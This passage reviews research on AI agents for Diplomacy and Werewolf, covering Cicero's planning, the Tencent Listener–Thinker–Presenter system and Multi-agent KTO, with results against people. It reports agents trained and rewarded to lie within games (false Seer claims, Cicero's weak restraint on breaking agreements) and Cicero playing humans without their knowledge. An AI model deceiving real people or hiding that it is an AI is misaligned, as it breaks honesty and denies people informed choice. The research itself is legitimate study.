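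Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than anyone who played more than two games. The Elo ratings here also adjust for the power each player was assigned. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The person in second place had an average score of 25 per cent over 13 games.

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or to separate it clearly from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is 4 points, with a standard error of roughly 6. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much harder to attribute to luck. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, although the agents had trained for the intended schedule.

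Three experts also reviewed the agents' games without knowing which agent was which, each looking at seven different games per agent. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version was better. Two experts thought Diplodocus-Low was exceptional or very strong, while the third thought it was very weak.

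The experts' comments on the other agents are more consistent. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, including players it was about to attack, and one expert pointed out that signalling friendship to every other power is the same as signalling nothing. DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't account for them turning against it. In one game, it repeatedly played Turkey as if Russia would not attack, and the expert who reviewed that game thought DORA didn't allow for people being vindictive.

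### How Cicero plans

Cicero also has to take the conversation into account, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained its anchor policy to predict moves from both the board and the dialogue. In one example, Cicero was playing France and had just offered England a truce, and its moves were compared across three possible replies. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85 per cent probability that the English fleet would withdraw, and it withdrew its own. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack and sent its fleet against Edinburgh. When England agreed on condition that France moved its units out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left those units in place, since moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

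The planner starts from what people usually do after such a conversation, then adjusts for whether the other player would gain by doing something else. If England promises to withdraw but would gain a lot by attacking, the predicted chance of an attack rises. The planner does not separately judge whether the message is a lie.

Because conversations are private, Cicero can't use one set of predictions for everybody. If it has agreed with England to attack Germany, its prediction of Germany's orders shouldn't assume that Germany knows. Cicero therefore predicts each of the other six players' orders separately. To predict Germany's orders, it works out anchor policies for itself and Germany from the board and their conversation. It then runs DiL-piKL for this pair, while the other five players follow a policy learned through self-play that responds to the pair's moves.

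Six separate predictions still don't account for agreements among the other players. Suppose France attacks Munich half the time and Italy supports the attack half the time, always together. Treating these moves as independent would predict an unsupported attack a quarter of the time, although it never happens. To correct for this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves from its separate predictions. It then gives more weight to combinations that are more likely under a policy that links players' moves than under one that treats them as independent.

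Cicero finally picks the action with the highest total of:

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected score against the predicted moves, τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose that action after the same dialogue, and λ is 0.003. This λ is smaller than the values used to predict the other players, so the dialogue affects Cicero's expectations of others more than it affects Cicero's own moves.

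By a rough calculation, this restraint is weak. If people would keep an agreement 70 per cent of the time, the anchor gives keeping it an advantage of 0.003 × log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.0025. With u measured as a share of the final points, Cicero would break the agreement for any gain of more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Even if people would keep it 99 per cent of the time, a gain of 1.4 percentage points would be enough.

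The chosen action becomes Cicero's side of the intent that controls its messages. For the recipient's side, Cicero picks whichever of the recipient's likely actions would help Cicero most, and this determines what it asks for. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its most recent plan at the end of the turn.

Self-play presented a further problem, because simulating all the conversations in millions of turns would have been extremely expensive. The researchers instead used the fact that recorded moves already reflect what people arranged. They trained a joint anchor policy on the moves of all seven players together. If Italian support usually accompanies a French attack, this policy learns to give the pair a high probability, even though it never sees the messages in which the players agreed on it. The planning rule for self-play becomes:

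π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp[Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ]

In this version, a is a combination of all seven players' actions, and the sum is over the value of each player's own action to that player. As with Diplodocus, the anchor stays fixed during training.

With this shortcut, the value function has no dialogue input. Two games with the same board and past moves get the same value, even if an ally in one has just sworn revenge. Cicero's reasoning about dialogue also covers only the current turn's moves, so the planner can't calculate how a message might strengthen or damage a relationship over several game years.

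### Whether human data is necessary

Human games could teach an agent both skill and the conventions other players follow. The evidence that an agent needs them to learn skill is weak. DORA trained without human games and beat top players in the two-player variant, which uses the same map, units and orders as the full game. In the seven-player tests among agents, HedgeBot scored 14 per cent and Diplodocus 28 or 29, although both had the same kind of human data. Most of that difference probably came from self-play with the penalty, which HedgeBot lacked.

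There is little reason to expect more self-play to teach DORA the conventions it needs to cooperate with people, when two versions of DORA can't cooperate with each other.

The two needs are hard to separate completely. The experts who reviewed DORA's games criticised its tactics as well as its diplomacy, and one noticed that DORA made avoidable blunders even when working alone. This may be because DORA had practised only in positions that arise when it plays copies of itself, while people's habits lead to different ones. If so, human games also help by showing the agent which positions to practise.

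In the tournament, agents using human data did considerably better and were the only ones to reach expert level. Calling human data "necessary" is still too strong, because DORA, which had never seen a human game, scored 13 per cent against people, about the same as an ordinary participant.

It is less certain that an agent has to play like a human. BRBot modelled the other players on human games, but its training did not penalize it for departing from human play, and it still scored 23 per cent against people. Most of the benefit may therefore come from predicting others correctly. Diplodocus did much better than BRBot in games among agents, but this could be because it had trained against stronger and more varied players.

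The need for human data also depends on the game. Self-play from scratch was enough to beat experts at six-player poker, perhaps because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. DeepRole also learned to play Avalon without human games. But according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, methods for training agents to cooperate with strangers without human data have worked only in simplified settings.

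When players can talk, an agent also needs to use human language. Self-play has made bargaining agents drift into unreadable messages, even when they started with human language. A language model can learn English from ordinary text, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from records of the game.

These experiments also do not show how many human games an agent needs, because they compare agents that learned from about 46,000 games with one that learned from none. If agents mainly learn conventions from human data and skill from self-play, a few hundred human games might provide much of the benefit. Retraining Diplodocus on progressively smaller sets of human games would test this.

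## Learning Werewolf from recorded human speech

Cicero's dialogue model writes its messages to fit a list of planned moves, which works because Diplomacy players mostly write about moves. Werewolf players make few moves and talk a lot. In the games that Wu and colleagues recorded at Tencent AI Lab, speeches average about 90 seconds, during which a player might accuse someone, vouch for someone else, claim a role and report what they learned overnight. Usually the only public move that follows is a vote.

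A player's planned vote determines little of what their speech should contain. Two players may intend to vote against Player 3, but one claims to be the Witch and names the person she saved, while the other claims to be a plain villager. When Wu and colleagues categorised the items in the recorded speeches, 26.6 per cent were statements about whether someone was a werewolf and 8.9 per cent were about voting.

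The researchers also fine-tuned a language model on the recordings to test how well speeches predict actions. Given the full game state and all the speeches from 100 test games, the model predicted 30 to 37 per cent of the players' next actions, depending on the day. This score is low partly because the wolves choose their first victim before anyone has spoken. But the model predicted only 43 to 45 per cent of votes, partly because early speakers often name several suspects and make up their minds after hearing the others.

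An agent that represented each speech only by the speaker's next action won 34.4 per cent of its games, against 53.5 per cent for the researchers' own design. This agent was a rough imitation of Cicero, because its action labels came from GPT-4, a general language model, rather than from a model trained for the job. The result is good evidence that actions are too narrow a label for Werewolf speech, but weaker evidence about how a full version of Cicero would have done.

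### Recording 6,000 hours of speech

Earlier human data for Werewolf was scarce. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) used 32 five-player games that 15 people played by text chat. It turned them into 3,840 training logs by separating each player's viewpoint and renumbering the other players in every possible way. The renumbering teaches a model that the numbers assigned to players don't matter, but it adds no new arguments or lies.

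FanLang-9 contains roughly 18,800 Werewolf games, which Wu and colleagues recorded as spectators on the online platform Fanlang. Software logged the votes and the use of special abilities. The dataset includes about 260,000 speeches, totalling about 6,000 hours of audio. The wolves won 50.7 per cent of games.

The researchers then had to transcribe speech full of slang, such as "gold water", which means a player whom the Seer has inspected and found good. They gave the speech recogniser a list of common Werewolf terms and trained it further on about 127 hours of speech that they had annotated. Its character error rate, which measures mistakes relative to the length of the correct transcript, fell from 4.5 to 3.7 per cent. An average speech of 500 characters would therefore contain 18 or 19 errors, about four fewer than before. Any of these could still matter if it changed which player was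 being accused, for example from Player 4 to Player 7.

### One speech through the system

The Tencent agent has three parts. The Listener turns speech into a table, the Thinker chooses the agent's actions and claims, and the Presenter turns those claims into speech.

Suppose Player 3, a wolf, says that he is the Seer, that he inspected Player 9 and found them good, and that he suspects Player 8. The Listener is a language model that first shortens the speech to fewer than 200 words and then extracts this table:

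| Player | What the speech claims |
|---|---|
| 3 (the speaker) | Is the Seer and inspected Player 9 |
| 8 | Might be a werewolf |
| 9 | The Seer inspected them and found them good |

The other six rows are empty. The Listener doesn't estimate whether Player 3 is lying, so the correct label is in the speech itself. This makes its task much easier than inferring a plan from a Diplomacy message.

Suppose the agent is Player 5, a plain villager, and speaks next. The Thinker, a fairly small neural network, takes in the tables from the speeches so far, the votes, the deaths and Player 5's private information. It estimates every player's role, chooses actions such as votes, and fills in a table for Player 5's own speech. If Player 8 had already convincingly claimed to be the Seer, the Thinker might estimate that Player 3 is a wolf. Its table could then list Player 5 as a villager and Player 3 as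 a wolf, and include Player 5's plan to vote against Player 3. When the agent plays a wolf, the table usually has to differ from the Thinker's information about the roles.

The Presenter, another language model, writes a speech from this table and the history of the game. The Listener then extracts a table from the draft, and the system compares it with the Thinker's. Claims about the speaker must match exactly, and claims about others must be consistent with the instructions. If the draft fails, the Presenter tries again. After too many failures, the agent uses a speech generated by fixed rules.

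The researchers trained both language models, the Listener and the Presenter, on the same human speeches. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, labelled about 260,000 speeches with tables. To train the Listener, which has 6 billion parameters, the researchers used each speech as the input and its table as the answer. To train the Presenter, they reversed each pair, using the table as the instruction and the speech as the answer. No player wrote these instructions, but a table can serve as one because it describes what the player said.

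Cicero's developers relabelled many false promises, but a wolf's false claim to be the Seer is still labelled as a Seer claim in the Werewolf data. The Thinker learns from these examples in which situations human wolves tell that lie.

### Training the Thinker

The Thinker learns from three objectives at once:

L = αL_BC + L_RL + βL_id

L_BC is the usual imitation penalty, applied to game actions and to each entry in the speech table. L_RL is the reinforcement learning objective. L_id penalises wrong estimates of the players' roles. The weights α and β scale the imitation and role-prediction terms. Some training games replay human records, and in the others the Thinker chooses its own actions and claims.

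In self-play, one player's table goes straight to the other players without being turned into speech. This saves a lot of computing because no language model has to run. As a result, reinforcement learning can teach the Thinker which claims work, but not which wording makes them persuasive. The wording depends on the language model and, in the fine-tuned version, on the human speeches.

The rewards cover more than winning. A villager gains 2 points for voting against a wolf and loses 2 for voting against someone on their own side. A wolf gains 4 points for winning and loses 4 for losing, and it also gains points when the other side's Thinkers become more likely to misidentify its role. The reward for looking like the Seer is four times as large as for looking like a plain villager.

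The researchers trained separate models for the wolves and the villagers, and gave the wolves five training iterations for every one the villagers got. Wolves have the harder job because they must talk like villagers while protecting their partners and accusing innocent players. If the villagers had learned much faster, the wolves would have lost nearly every game and learned little about which lies were better. The researchers took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, another learns to spot them, and neither learns much if one gets far ahead.

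The researchers trained a population of four agents to keep them from settling on a single style. In each self-play game, about three of the nine players used the newest models and the rest used models picked at random from the last 500 saved versions, so a lie had to work against older versions as well as the newest ones.

### How well the Tencent agent played

The first test used 300 games from FanLang-9 and about 1,200 situations in which a villager was about to vote. The human villagers voted against wolves most accurately, followed by the Thinker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used without the Thinker, tended to become less accurate as the days passed and speeches accumulated, while the Thinker became more accurate. The test measures only the ability to find wolves, because the agents didn't have to persuade anyone.

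For the second test, five versions of the agent wrote about 2,000 speeches for some 400 situations in these games. Ten evaluators who knew Werewolf well ranked the speeches without knowing which version had written them, and marked those with obvious errors, such as a wolf admitting to being a wolf. For GPT-4, adding the Thinker raised the share of wolf speeches without such errors from 66.7 to 96.2 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the share rose only from 24.8 to 28.6 per cent, because it often revealed that it was a wolf despite instructions not to. The fine-tuned model with the Thinker also reached 96.2 per cent, and the evaluators ranked its speeches above those of GPT-4 without the Thinker.

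The researchers then ran complete games with three mixes of models, playing about 600 rounds with each mix. The table gives each version's overall win rate.

| Version | GPT-3.5 mix | GPT-4 mix | Mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without the Thinker | 36.7% | – | 33.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with the Thinker | 47.4% | – | 45.0% |
| GPT-4 without the Thinker | – | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4 with the Thinker | – | 41.1% | 46.3% |
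| Fine-tuned model with the Thinker | 50.3% | 43.1% | 45.9% |

The Thinker helped GPT-3.5 by 11 or 12 percentage points and GPT-4 by 3 or 4. The smaller gain is less certain because players on the same side win or lose together, so the 600 rounds contain fewer independent results than the number of players suggests. Both models are from 2023, so the table doesn't show how much the Thinker would help a current one.

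In the GPT-4 mix, wolves won 74 to 81 per cent of games, depending on the version, compared with about half of the human games. The AI villagers in that mix were evidently poor at acting on their suspicions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 without the Thinker being too cautious about voting and using its abilities.

Finally, 13 people played a total of 200 rounds, each with one person and eight AI players. Four of the AI players used GPT-4 with the Thinker, and four used the fine-tuned model. The people won 40.5 per cent of the time, and the two AI versions won 46.9 and 45.3 per cent. With 200 rounds, the margin of error on the human figure is about 7 points either way, so the AI players may not have been better.

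The design also makes it hard to judge individual skill. A person on the villagers' side had five AI teammates and could lose because of their mistakes. The eight AI players had learned from the same Thinker how to make and interpret claims, while the person had to adapt to them.

People still found the AI wolves suspicious. The wolves tended to act as a group, for instance by all voting against the same player. Human wolves in FanLang-9 vote against a partner 15.7 per cent of the time, often enough that voting against a wolf doesn't prove a player is innocent. The AI wolves may have fooled mainly other AI players. Wu and colleagues did not test one AI player among eight people, which would have shown whether the agent could take part in an ordinary human game. They thought such a test would be difficult because people vary so much in how they talk and play.

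### Adding the players' reasons

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses games in which 17 experienced players wrote down their reasoning as they played. Some had played more than a thousand games. The researchers, from ByteDance and Fudan University, collected 331 games for training and kept another 51 for testing. The training games contain 3,759 speeches, while FanLang-9 has about 70 times as many.

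Players explained their night actions and votes, and outlined each speech before giving it. In one example, a wolf has pretended to be the Seer and accused Player 5 of being a wolf. He notes that he now has to vote against Player 5, because a real Seer would, and voting differently would lose him the villagers' trust. The FanLang-9 data would contain the claim and the vote but not the connection between them.

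Ye and colleagues fine-tuned language models from the Qwen2.5 family to write out their reasoning before acting. Before a speech, for example, the model lists the role it will present, the role it will assign to each other player, and whom it will ask people to vote against. This outline is much like the Thinker's table, but a single model writes both the outline and the speech, and it receives the other players' full speeches. Ye and colleagues criticise the Tencent design for reducing speech to structured facts, which discards detail and ties the agent to one set of roles.

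The fine-tuning set had about 25,000 examples. Roughly 12,000 came from the annotated games and another 12,000 were general text. The remaining 752 explained Werewolf terms and tactics, including how a wolf can impersonate the Seer.

### Learning from labelled speeches and votes

A model that imitates experts can also learn their mistakes, because even experts make bad decisions and sometimes win anyway. The researchers therefore had their model play alongside several others and judged individual actions in those games. They then used these judgments to train the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

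Many methods of learning from preferences need two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. These are awkward to collect in Werewolf, where the game moves on after each speech. KTO needs only one response, y, to a situation, x, and a label that says whether the response was desirable or unacceptable. It starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of the response:

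r = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. The value of a desirable response is then:

v = λσ(β(r − z))

The function σ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1, z is the average divergence between the two models, and λ and β are constants. For an unacceptable response, r − z becomes z − r, so the value rises as the response becomes less likely. The training objective is to maximize these values.

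Suppose z is 0 and both constants are 1. A desirable response whose probability hasn't changed has a value of 0.5. Doubling its probability raises the value to 0.67, and doubling it again raises it only to 0.80. These shrinking gains reduce the incentive to move the model further from its starting point.

The labels came from three sources. Simple rules covered most night actions and votes. For example, poisoning a wolf was desirable and poisoning a villager was not. The researchers labeled speeches by the vote that followed, so a wolf's speech counted as desirable if the wolf survived and unacceptable if the players voted the wolf out. A separate language model checked whether speeches contradicted the known facts of the game. In total, the researchers collected 12,000 desirable and 8,000 unacceptable responses.

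Judging each action separately worked better than judging it by the game's result. In tests with 14-billion-parameter models, the version trained on separate judgements averaged a 54.5 per cent win rate, compared with 45.8 per cent for a version that treated everything the winners did as desirable.

### Results against models and people

In the main tests, one model controlled all six players on the villagers' side and another controlled the three wolves. Each pair of models played 100 games, switching sides halfway. The 72-billion-parameter version of Multi-agent KTO won 61 per cent of its games on average, compared with 49.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

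Multi-agent KTO's win rate varied widely by opponent. It won 88 per cent of its games against GPT-4o mini, the weakest opponent, 65 per cent against GPT-4o, and 53 per cent against the researchers' own version of the Tencent design. Over 100 games, a 53 per cent win rate is indistinguishable from an even match.

Fourteen people, each with more than a thousand games of experience, took part in the human tests. A team of AI players won 12 of 20 games against a team of people, winning five of ten as the villagers and seven of ten as the wolves. The seven wins are encouraging because six people were trying to find three AI wolves, and Wu and colleagues had not tested games with a human majority. But with only 20 games, the overall result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

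Another 30 games mixed two to seven people with various AI players. Multi-agent KTO won 61.8 per cent of its games, with a reported margin of plus or minus 8.3 points, while people averaged 54 per cent. Together, these results support the claim that it can compete with experienced players, but they don't show that it is better.

After the games, the human players had to say whether each of the other players was human or AI. They correctly identified GPT-4o as AI 76.6 per cent of the time and Multi-agent KTO 48.9 per cent. Nobody had told them beforehand that AI players were present, though the question probably made them suspect it.

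Ye and colleagues also report that the model adapts to a new game in which a Hunter replaces the Guard, a villager who can protect one player each night. There it averaged 56.3 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4o's 56.0, and lost slightly more often than it won when playing directly against GPT-4o. The Hunter also wasn't entirely new to the model, because although the preference data came only from games with a Guard, 134 of the annotated human games included a Hunter.

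### What the human records added

The clearest evidence from the Tencent system is that the wolves completely stopped claiming to be the Seer when the researchers let the imitation weight α fall to zero during training. They pretended to be plain villagers instead, even though looking like the Seer earned a larger reward. Posing as a villager is easier, since a false Seer has to invent inspection results every day and defend them against the real Seer. The researchers therefore lowered α from 0.1 only as far as 0.01, which kept the human tactic available, much as piKL's anchor does in Diplomacy.

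This shows that human records changed how the wolves lied, but not that this helped them win more often. Wu and colleagues report no win rate for wolves trained without imitation, or for a Thinker trained only by imitation. The gains in the table of model mixes come from both kinds of training together. Some human knowledge also entered through the rewards. For example, the Seer got points for revealing their role and reporting inspections correctly.

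With the same Thinker, the 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the recorded speech understood and wrote speeches about as well as GPT-4. The human examples may have made up for the smaller model's weaker general ability, but the researchers didn't test that model without fine-tuning.

Multi-agent KTO uses the 51 held-out games to compare its model before and after it learned from people. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter model voted against wolves when playing on the villagers' side, and how often it correctly predicted another player's side.

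| Stage of training | Votes against wolves | Correct side |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 model | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| After fine-tuning on human data | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| After preference learning | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| Human players | 76.7% | 76.1% |

Fine-tuning accounts for all of the improvement in judging sides and more than half of the improvement in voting. It probably also explains most of the human-like style, since people identified the fine-tuned model correctly only 53.0 per cent of the time before any preference learning. The researchers did not train a version on the same games without the experts' written reasoning, so it is unknown how much that reasoning added, though it was probably the most expensive part of the data.

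Human records were much less useful for preference learning. When the researchers took the desirable and unacceptable examples from the annotated games instead of new ones, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged only 37.4 per cent, well below the 49.9 per cent of the fine-tuned model it was meant to improve. This may be because such examples correct the experts' mistakes rather than the model's own. A version fine-tuned only on the experts' desirable actions also did worse than the version trained on everything, averaging 48.3 per cent against 50.0, perhaps because it had less data.

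Training on new games worked better when the opponents varied. Preference learning from games against a range of models gave an average of 53.4 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent when the model played only copies of itself. The self-play version beat the fine-tuned model it came from in 62 per cent of their games but lost more often to GPT-4o. It had apparently learned to exploit habits it shared with the copies it trained against.

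Neither team trained its full system without human games, so it is unclear how much the records contribute overall. Training without human games is possible. *CaM-Wolf* (2026), for instance, draws its training examples from 500 games that a language model played against itself. *MultiMind* (2025) uses human recordings at a later stage, first training a model of players' suspicions on AI games and then fine-tuning it on 163 videos of people playing. Applying Multi-agent KTO directly to the original Qwen2.5 model and testing the result against the same experienced players would show how much the system's play depends on the 331 annotated games.

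## What human negotiation contributes to winning at Diplomacy

Cicero plans its moves and negotiates in English, and either ability could explain a good result against people. In its 2022 test, it used both and beat most players in a fast online league. Simulations and later games with people suggest that much of this success came from planning, although Cicero would probably have done considerably worse without negotiating.

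### Cicero's league games

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a blitz league on webDiplomacy, where each negotiation lasted five minutes. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. Meta AI described this as more than twice the opponents' average, which is accurate but slightly exaggerates Cicero's advantage, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent and every point Cicero gained lowered the other players' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 per cent.

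Cicero ranked fourth of the 46 participants who played more than one game, which put it in the top 10 per cent. It ranked tenth of all 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only once, and one good game can put anyone near the top. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, Cicero came second to a person whose average score was 35.1 per cent over 11 games.

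Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The ranking used each participant's best three games out of a maximum of six. Only six participants played at least five games, so most could discard fewer bad results.

Cicero's human opponents varied in skill. Fourteen of the 82 averaged a score of zero, though 13 of those 14 played only one game. The results are good evidence that Cicero was better than a typical player in this league, but they don't show that it was better than the best human players.

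The short turns may have helped Cicero. A person has to divide five minutes among six conversations, while Cicero used a separate machine for each one and could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. In games where players have a day or more per turn, this advantage would mostly disappear. People would also have more time to ask about Cicero's plans, which it explained badly. Because its intents contained only moves, Cicero had little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or give a reason. All 40 games came from one league, so it is unclear how well Cicero would do in long negotiations.

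### Playing without telling people

webDiplomacy's notice about AI research also tells users that some game modes include AI agents. However, nobody told the league players which games included Cicero, and the site hid usernames during play. After one game, a player suggested in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this didn't lead other players to identify it.

Bakhtin and colleagues gave two reasons for not telling the players about Cicero. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they expected disclosure to make the comparison unfair because people treat artificial partners differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players had said they tried to identify the agent to attack it. When the research ended, the team told all participants about Cicero, asked permission to publish their conversations, and offered ways to get in touch.

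The main objection is that this permission came too late. Someone who didn't want to spend two hours negotiating with a research system had no chance to refuse, and agreeing afterwards to publish a conversation isn't the same as agreeing to take part. The site's general notice doesn't solve the problem, because a user who reads that certain modes include AI agents could reasonably assume that the others don't.

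The direct harm was probably small, since Diplomacy players expect their opponents to deceive them, though they also expect those opponents to be people. In their discussion of ethics, Bakhtin and colleagues warn that conversational agents could manipulate people. They also mention rules that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings.

Keeping the comparison fair is a good reason to hide which player is the agent, but a weaker reason to hide that an agent is playing. In the Diplodocus tournament, everyone knew that one of the seven players was an AI agent. Telling the league players the same would have given them a choice, although an agent that writes messages is easier to identify than one that only submits orders.

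### Whether the talk or the planning won the games

Bakhtin and colleagues ran simulated games in which they removed parts of Cicero and measured its score against six copies of another agent. They did not run the most direct test of what negotiation contributes, which would compare the full Cicero with a silent version in games against people.

| Version of Cicero | Against six imitation agents | Against six full Ciceros |
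|---|---|---|
| Full version | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | Not tested |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Uses a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |

Cicero scored less than half as much against the imitation agents when it didn't talk. This probably exaggerates the value of talking, because those agents respond too readily to friendly chatter. Full versions of Cicero are harder to influence in this way, but a version that neither wrote nor read messages still scored 3.8 percentage points less against them. Replacing the value function that Cicero learned through self-play lowered its score by 6.1 points. Both losses are too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between them could be due to chance, so these games don't show whether dialogue or the value function matters more.

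The no-press agent Diplodocus-High averaged 27 per cent against people when nobody could talk, but only 11.3 per cent against six imitation agents that could talk to each other. The opponents were different, so the drop isn't purely an effect of the agent's silence. Still, excellent planning evidently doesn't guarantee a good result when everyone else can arrange support in private.

Bakhtin and colleagues also compared the orders Cicero played in the league games with those it would have chosen at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. Negotiation raised the number of coordinated support moves, in which one player backed a move that another actually made, from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players averaged 3.5. This comparison misses some of negotiation's value, because the orders at the start of a turn already reflect conversations from earlier turns.

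Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested the effect of message content in 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. In 60 games, the three wrote normally. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the remaining 60, they sent random messages from old Diplomacy games, matched to the sender, recipient and year.

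The content of messages made little difference to Cicero's results. It did best when it sent only messages about actions, but the gain over random messages was just 0.2 supply centres (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero's results depend mainly on its tactics.

This comparison suggests that Ciceros get little from the details of each other's messages, which fits the earlier simulations in which removing intents made almost no difference. It doesn't show that Cicero could do without talking, because random messages aren't the same as silence and each copy that could talk had only two others that could answer. A gain of 0.9 centres would also be quite useful in a game where players hold about five on average.

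### Games with people who knew about Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The people, recruited through Diplomacy forums, knew in advance that they would face a computer. They received at least $70 per game. Games lasted about three hours, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues say strongly suggests superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. The probability of it winning 20 or more by luck would still be only roughly 1 per cent. Cicero also averaged more centres than people with each of the seven powers, although the gap was only 0.2 for Italy. Having several copies in the same game may have helped too, since they had the same habits of play.

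Before each negotiation, human players entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan. They also counted broken commitments, in which a player promised a move and then didn't make it. To find suggestions and promises, they trained a program to turn messages into machine-readable descriptions of the actions mentioned.

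| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Both made suggestions in about 8 per cent of their messages, but Cicero sent roughly twice as many messages per player.

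The measure may understate how useful Cicero's requests were. Cicero asks for moves that it already considers likely, and a request doesn't count as persuasion if the recipient was already planning the move, even though it can help by confirming the plan. People may also have resisted Cicero because they recognised it as an AI, rather than because its arguments were worse. In 45 per cent of responses to the survey after the games, respondents agreed that human players had communicated transparently, compared with 17 per cent for the AI players.

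The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that the program had caught 71 per cent of the broken commitments, but only about half of the cases it flagged were real. It also missed false promises of an alliance, because these don't mention a particular move. Cicero's lower rate is therefore only weak evidence that it kept its word more often, and the measure covers only part of what people mean by honesty.

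The human players also marked their own lies and any messages they believed were lies. They suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages but only 7.1 per cent of other people's, even though the program found fewer broken commitments by Cicero. They recognised only five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

People told 273 lies to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7 per cent of all messages from people, compared with 0.6 per cent for the lies people told each other. Both percentages use the same total, although people wrote to Cicero more often than to one another. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, lies made up about 5 per cent of those to Cicero and 2 per cent of those to people, so the relative difference is smaller but still substantial.

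This supports Meta's concern that disclosure changes how people play, and weakens the claim that Cicero can pass as human. The researchers scored players' guesses about who was a bot using an F-score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of bots found, and equals 1 for perfect identification. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Even people meeting Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. Cicero went largely undetected in the league partly because people there had little reason to look for it.

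Wongkamjan and colleagues planned another five to ten games in which Cicero could send people only messages about actions. Comparing these games with the original ones would show how much Cicero's ordinary conversation helps it against people, though only a large effect would be detectable with so few games.

### Which kinds of message go with success

Even if Cicero's messages contribute less than its planning, skilled people might still gain a lot from theirs. Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, looked for such an effect in the games from *It Takes Two to Lie*. Crowd workers labelled sentences in which players discussed moves, shared information, gave reasons or were friendly. These labels helped predict who would win, but were not enough to predict whether the recipient would trust a message. The workers labelled only sentences that the sender intended as true,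 so the labels show little about how the same tactics work in a lie.

Li, Ng and colleagues adapted these categories into eight tactics for their 2025 study at Carnegie Mellon University. A language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the webDiplomacy messages, and its labels matched the experts' closely for apologies and compliments but less closely for personal thoughts. The site's administrator had chosen games with more than three experienced, reliable players and no missed moves, so the results may not apply to beginners.

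The researchers compared each player's use of the tactics with the number of supply centres they gained or lost that year. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column comes from a separate analysis that takes message length into account. A positive number there means that, among players who wrote about the same amount, those who used the tactic more often tended to gain more centres.

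| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Coefficient allowing for message length |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight correlations are positive but small. Even discussing moves accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in yearly gains. When the researchers controlled for message length, only discussing moves and building rapport still had a clear positive relationship with gains. Much of the original pattern may therefore exist because successful players write more.

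Li, Ng and colleagues conclude that appeals to credibility and logic work best and that players distrust emotional ones, but their coefficients don't support this well. Giving reasons, the only tactic they classify as logical, has a negative coefficient, while building rapport, which they classify as emotional, has the second-highest positive one. The individual coefficients are also hard to interpret because players who use one tactic a lot tend to use the others too.

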